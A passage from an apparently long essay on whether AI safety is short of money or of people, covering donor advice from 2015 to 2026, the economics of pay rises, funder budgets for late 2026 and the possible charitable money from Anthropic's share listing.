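The manager has more reason to apply straight away. Employers report few suitable people for operations and team leadership, and he can learn enough about AI safety in weeks or months if the optimistic estimates are right. Interviewers may not recognise his experience, as other career-changers have found, so he should offer to do a small paid project first. He should keep his job while he searches, because it funds donations that do good every year.

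If the manager gets an offer, he has to compare the donations he would give up with his advantage over the next candidate. A commenter on Ball's post reported that leaders surveyed in 2024 put the median gap in value between their first and second choices at $225,000 for senior staff and $50,000 for junior staff. Another commenter thought these gaps were too large, because repeating the hiring process might well pick someone else. A gap of $225,000 equals more than five years of the manager's donations. If the true gap is a fifth of that, it equals about 13 months of donations, and the choice depends on how long he would stay.

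## Contradictory advice about funding

Comparing a job with five years of donations assumes that the hospital manager's $40,000 a year does some good. Many people who took "talent-constrained" at face value came to doubt this. They reasoned that AI safety is short of people, that a field short of people cannot use more money, and that donations to it therefore do little.

According to agent18, effective altruism organisations surveyed in 2019 rated their shortage of talent at three out of five and their shortage of money at one out of five. Those organisations already had funders, and the low score for money means only that they wanted something else more. 80,000 Hours had written in 2018 that extra donations are usually still valuable even in a field that mainly lacks one particular skill.

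### What money buys under each claim

Funders can pay to find people, train them, assess them, or persuade them to move. The second premise only covers paying people who are ready to start. The times in the table are approximate.

| If the field has | Money can pay for | Time before more work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant shortage | Outreach, stipends, moving costs | Months if able people exist elsewhere, years if they first need a degree |
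| A skills mismatch | Targeted courses, paid leave to retrain | Weeks or months to teach an outsider about AI safety, years to gain experience in government |
| A senior shortage | Salaries that experienced people will accept, staff who free seniors' time | Months for managers from other industries, years for research leaders |
| A vetting limit | Assessors, paid trials, shared references | Months |
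| A training limit | Research managers, programme staff | Months, if such people will come |

When a programme is short of applicants, a higher stipend can attract people who would not otherwise apply. The professional in Pivotal's calculator had a 10 per cent chance of a place worth £1,500 to them, so applying was worth £150, less than the value of the three hours the form would take. Raising the stipend by £4,000 would make the place worth £5,500 and applying worth £550, three times the value of those hours. A programme with 40 places would have to pay every fellow the higher rate, adding £160,000 to its costs.

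When the problem is a skills mismatch, the donor pays for people's time to learn. According to Manifund's *AI safety funder bulletin*, BlueDot Impact offers career transition grants of up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, and takes 12 days on average to decide. Such a grant suits a hospital manager who needs four months to learn the field much better than a young researcher who needs ten years in government.

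Relieving a shortage of senior staff takes more money but has a larger effect. Suppose an experienced manager would accept a job for $150,000 a year more than the employer has offered, and could supervise five new researchers whose salaries the employer can already pay. A donor who covers the difference adds five researchers for $30,000 each per year. Funding five more junior posts instead would add none, because the employer lacks the managers to supervise them.

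Vetting costs little compared with the grants it leads to. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors share a panel of part-time evaluators, adds 2 per cent to each grant to pay them. It expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, so 15 evaluators would share at most $900,000. A large funder can easily afford evaluators and lacks only suitable candidates, so a donation towards evaluators' pay would change little. Such a donation could matter at a small fund with one employee.

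Money can also raise the output of a laboratory's existing staff. Researchers who wait days for computing time get more done if somebody pays for more of it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, along with higher salaries.

### Posts that nobody can fill

The donor's inference holds for the invented organisation that had money for 12 posts but could supervise only four new people. At $100,000 a post, it has $800,000 for posts it cannot fill. If a donor gives $400,000 for four more posts, it will have 12 empty posts instead of eight. It also doesn't need a gift to pay for a fourth senior researcher, because it could use the unspent money.

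That is true of one organisation. The same $400,000 could go to a fellowship that trains research managers, or to another laboratory that has suitable applicants and available supervisors but no money for salaries. The inference would hold for the whole field only if every such use had run out, meaning that higher pay would attract nobody, training would produce nobody in time, and nobody already in the field could use better equipment.

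If research leaders take ten years to develop and a donor expects the decisive work on AI to happen within five, paying to train them is close to worthless to that donor. Coefficient Giving is uncertain but thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and it considers most of its work worthwhile either way. A donor who agrees about the timing should prefer recruiting managers from other industries or buying computing time, which work within months, to funding courses for undergraduates.

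### Advice from 2015 to 2026

Advice to donors has changed several times, partly because the facts changed and partly because different advisers were making different claims.

| Date | Source | Advice or finding | Claim behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 80,000 Hours | Focus less on giving and more on direct work | Applicant, skills and senior shortages, undivided |
| March 2019 | *EA is vetting-constrained* | Vet more, and fund more new organisations | Vetting limit |
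| July 2021 | 80,000 Hours | Money has grown faster than people; lean slightly towards giving now | Too few people for the money, reason unstated |
| 2024 | MATS | Organisations with fewer than ten staff are generally short of money | A shortage of money, not of people |
| April 2026 | Kairos and Constellation | Train more generalists | Skills mismatch |
| May 2026 | lukeprog | Become a grantmaker | Vetting limit |

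The first and fourth rows only seem to conflict. In 2015, Benjamin Todd compared large donors with the whole supply of researchers, while MATS described very small laboratories, mostly built around one person's ideas. Rich donors can have more money than they can place while a group of six people cannot pay a seventh. The vetting limit helps explain this, because a busy assessor can place far more money with one established laboratory than with ten unknown ones. Some small groups may also be short of money because funders examined their work closely and thought little of it.

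The 2019 advice conflicts with the 2015 advice only if the earlier article meant a shortage of applicants. *EA is vetting-constrained* starts from the observation that many talented people could not find jobs, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of able applicants but fits easily with a shortage of people who can lead research.

Todd's 2021 comparison is compatible with both. For a few years after 2015, no new donor appeared on the scale of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, so the number of people had a chance to catch up with the funding. 80,000 Hours explained that high returns on donors' investments and the creation of FTX then moved the balance back towards money. Todd put annual donations at about $420 million, or roughly 1 per cent of the $46 billion committed. In his illustration of a movement of 7,500 people, donors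 had committed about $6 million per person and were spending $56,000 per person each year. Both sums cover every cause, including global health.

Donors may have spent at a rate of 1 per cent because they found too few good projects, lacked the staff to assess them, or preferred to invest and give later. The comparison is therefore good evidence that money was plentiful in 2021 but poor evidence about what was missing. It was also out of date within 16 months, because FTX collapsed and much of the committed money disappeared.

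Some advice differs because it concerns different causes. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a 2018 forum post, concluded that earning to give is a very good choice for people who care most about poverty, while those who prioritize animals may do better to contribute their skills. A donor who read only the headline claim about "the movement" could have applied advice about AI safety to decisions about funding malaria nets.

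Some of the advice really does conflict, for example on how high the bar for funding should be. The 2019 writer wanted funders to be more generous with first grants to new organisations, while Coefficient Giving says it will keep turning down many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. They therefore disagree about whether to fund a decent but unremarkable proposal. Which is right depends on what the money would otherwise fund, and that is hard for outsiders to estimate.

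If large funders leave money unspent because they have too few grantmakers, as Luke Muehlhauser wrote in May, a gift made through one of them now may also sit unspent. In that case, Todd's advice to lean towards giving now makes sense mainly for donors who can choose a recipient themselves or use a fund that decides quickly.

The two calls of 2026 compete for people more than for money. Large funders could pay for both a generalist programme and more assessors. But somebody who understands AI safety, judges people well and can run a project would make a good programme manager or grantmaker, and can take only one of the jobs. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move large sums, but that is an argument for grantmaking only if projects are ready for the money, and those projects need managers too.

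Calls like these also go out of date within months. In September, Coefficient Giving said it was "hiring aggressively". According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, its careers page listed no open posts by 15 October, though visitors could register a general interest or propose a new organisation. The two statements are compatible, since employers hire in rounds, but a reader who had prepared for months to answer the May call would have found nothing to apply for.

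### Whether low pay means too little money

Vipul Naik suggests in an essay that if nobody suitable will take a post at the salary on offer, the employer is paying too little. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* summarises the essay and notes that there are considerations on the other side.

A 2018 article by 80,000 Hours on talent gaps explains why raising pay to attract one more person can cost an employer much more than that person's salary. Suppose ten staff earn $100,000 each, and the employer has to offer 10 per cent more to hire an eleventh. If it gives the existing staff the same rise for fairness, it pays $110,000 for the new employee and another $100,000 for the ten rises. The hire therefore costs $210,000, about double the old salary.

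The result depends on how many people already work there and how many the rise attracts. With 50 existing staff, the same rise costs $500,000, so one newcomer effectively costs $610,000. If the rise brings two people to the organisation of ten, the cost falls to $160,000 each. The guess in the 2017 survey, that 10 per cent more hires would add 30 per cent to total costs, was more pessimistic. If "hires" meant staff, each extra person would cost three times as much as the average employee did before.

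Suppose an employer can't find anyone suitable for a post at $100,000 and would need $210,000 to fill it. Whether the employer is short of money or people depends on what the new hire's work is worth. If it is worth $300,000 a year, an employer that has $210,000 should raise pay, and one that doesn't is short of money. If it is worth $150,000, the employer should leave the post empty however much money it has. All three employers look the same to an outsider, because each has a vacancy that nobody suitable will fill for $100,000. An employer is therefore only short of people at a given price, and a donor needs to know how much it would take to fill the post.

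An employer can avoid most of the extra cost by raising pay only for the scarce job. 80,000 Hours recommended that organisations seriously consider this, but did not expect it to solve the whole problem. Existing staff may resent the difference, and higher pay can attract people who want the job for the wrong reasons. Higher pay at large organisations can also make hiring harder for small ones. One commenter on the article had often heard people treat a large organisation's starting salary as the norm. Another replied that organisations may also struggle to recruit and keep staff if they hold pay down together.

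A pay rise leaves the AI safety field with more people than it would otherwise have if it brings in an engineer from a bank or keeps someone from leaving for one, but not if it moves a researcher from one safety nonprofit to another. Donors who fund higher salaries should therefore ask where the new people will come from.

#### The case against buying talent

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued more broadly in 2021 that two average researchers need more coordination than one who is twice as good, and still do less. Such exceptional people are rare, and employers like hedge funds pay them according to what they can earn. The writer had friends who could expect at least $1 million a year in finance, and thought many top researchers could earn something similar. At that salary, $10 billion pays for 10,000 years of work, or 250 careers of 40 years.

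According to this argument, hiring altruists who accept lower pay doesn't solve the problem. For example, Alice earns $200,000 and would do research for $100,000. Hiring her seems to save $100,000, but if she would accept half her salary, she should also be willing to donate half of it, so the movement loses $100,000 in donations. The writer conceded that this inference fails in practice, because many people will take a larger pay cut for work they care about than they would donate.

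The other objections concern trust. Employers can't judge quality without long trials, and many talented people care more about their work than about money. A funder that can't check research also has to rely on the researcher wanting the same outcome. The writer would be uneasy to learn that the head of an AI safety organisation would take any job, even a harmful one, for enough money.

Someone from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, replied that it had done what the post called hard by using money to hire many researchers, some of whom would not otherwise have entered the area. Based on its hiring records, they said, it could hire many more with more funding. A critic answered that the new staff had produced nothing useful yet and that the organisation was hiring from a pool of people others had recruited. The first criticism was premature, because the staff had been there for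 only about two months. In response to the second, Rethink Priorities gave the example of a researcher whom several organisations had turned down before it hired her. One of its employees added that they had applied more or less on a whim, while planning a quite different career.

The two sides were partly describing different people. The post was about the rarest researchers, and the reply was about junior ones. Rethink Priorities thought there was a large surplus of juniors, and it could provide the mentors they lacked elsewhere. An organisation like that can hire more talent if it has more money.

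The post's arithmetic also looks different if the work is urgent, because ten thousand years of work could be 250 careers or 2,000 people working for five years. That is more people than the 1,400 Marcus Abramovitch assumed were working full-time on AI safety in 2026. At $1 million each, money would still be a serious way to enlarge the field, if 2,000 such people exist and would join.

### Money in late 2026

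The *AI safety funder bulletin* of 1 November 2026 gives the best overall picture of the funders, though many of its figures are best guesses and some money appears in more than one row. "Staff" here means people working on AI safety, including some who do not assess grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
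| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2 |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | 9 |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | 140 |

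On these figures, the total more than triples in a year, and Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72 to 54 per cent. Żurek's guess in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that it supplies well over half of philanthropic money fits 2025 better than 2026. The forecast for the OpenAI Foundation is the least well supported of the large numbers in the table. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of the grants. The category covers biological and cyber threats and young people as well as the safety of models.

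New funders are also less separate than they appear in the table. Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is personally paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying the other $34 million. More independent money comes from Astralis, which pools gifts from well over a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees, and from the German investor Jan Beckers, who in September committed €50 million over three to seven years.

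#### Which shortage funders report

In September, Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, said staff time was the main thing that kept it from doing more. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

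Funders can also move more money with the same staff by making larger grants. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The average grant in its main public AI database rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, although the database leaves out some grants, including the one to Resolution. Large grants can do a lot of good, but a group that needs $80,000 has to compete with them for investigators' time.

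Smaller funders lack money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make between 100 and 200 grants a year to individuals and new projects, made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and is still raising money. When grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed at Manifund, offered $1 million, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 got money. Funding the other 58 at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost another $1.8 million. A stricter funder would have rejected some of the 58, but reviewers had already vetted them, so lack of money held them back.

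BlueDot has filled part of the gap. By November it had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200, and had taken over Coefficient Giving's programme for people changing careers. But it aims its grants at individuals and new projects, and an organisation with six staff soon needs more than BlueDot's $200,000 maximum.

Projects that the main funder won't support may also lack money even when they are well known. Żurek says Coefficient Giving's public position keeps it from funding whole groups of projects. Muehlhauser said money from other sources is scarcer than his employer's, so organisations that want several funders can have a funding gap even when he thinks highly of them. An Anthropic employee wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that research charities have plenty of money while groups that lobby for AI legislation are still very short of it. American charities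 can do only limited lobbying, and gifts to groups that can do more are usually not tax-deductible, so large foundations are less useful to those groups.

#### The Anthropic money

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money. Anthropic gave 5 per cent of its shares to its own Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Shares pledged by employees and the company's matching gifts were worth about $70 billion more. The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, but those pledges are not legally binding.

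None of this money is promised to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as examples of what the fund might do, with AI's effects on jobs as one concern. It says the company keeps its safety research in-house. Employees can choose their own charities, and many may care about safety, but KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* also reports hopes among charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare.

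If even 5 per cent of the employees' $70 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $350 million a year, almost a fifth of the 2026 total. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Many gifts will also pass through donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later and have no minimum annual payout. The money could therefore take years to reach a laboratory.

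Coefficient Giving expects to receive some of the money from new AI fortunes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that these fortunes might add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, but that he had "basically no idea" how much would come through his organisation. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money it directed from funders other than Good Ventures had already more than doubled in 2025.

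TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if the next wave of safety money is shares in AI companies, a fall in the value of those shares would cut the budget for examining those companies' systems. Anthropic's shares moved by more than $30 in their first three trading sessions. A laboratory that hires 40 people based on a pledge of shares could face the same problem as those who planned around FTX money.

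The funding expected in later years also affects what a donor should do this year. Coefficient Giving argues that a dollar now is worth more than one in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. If much more money arrives in 2027 and 2028, this argument applies especially to gifts that prepare for that growth, such as those that train assessors and managers or keep a promising small group together until a large funder can consider funding it. It applies least to gifts to an organisation that already has unfilled posts.

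The hospital manager with $40,000 a year to give is too small a donor for most advisers. Longview's private funds take donors who give more than $100,000, and Coefficient Giving looks for those who give more than $250,000 a year. But he can read the public proposals on Manifund, or write to a small organisation and ask whom it would hire with his money, who would supervise that person, and why no larger funder has paid. If it names a candidate ready to start and a supervisor with time, and its funding application is waiting in a queue, his donation could put somebody to work within weeks. If it has been advertising the same funded post since January, he should give elsewhere.
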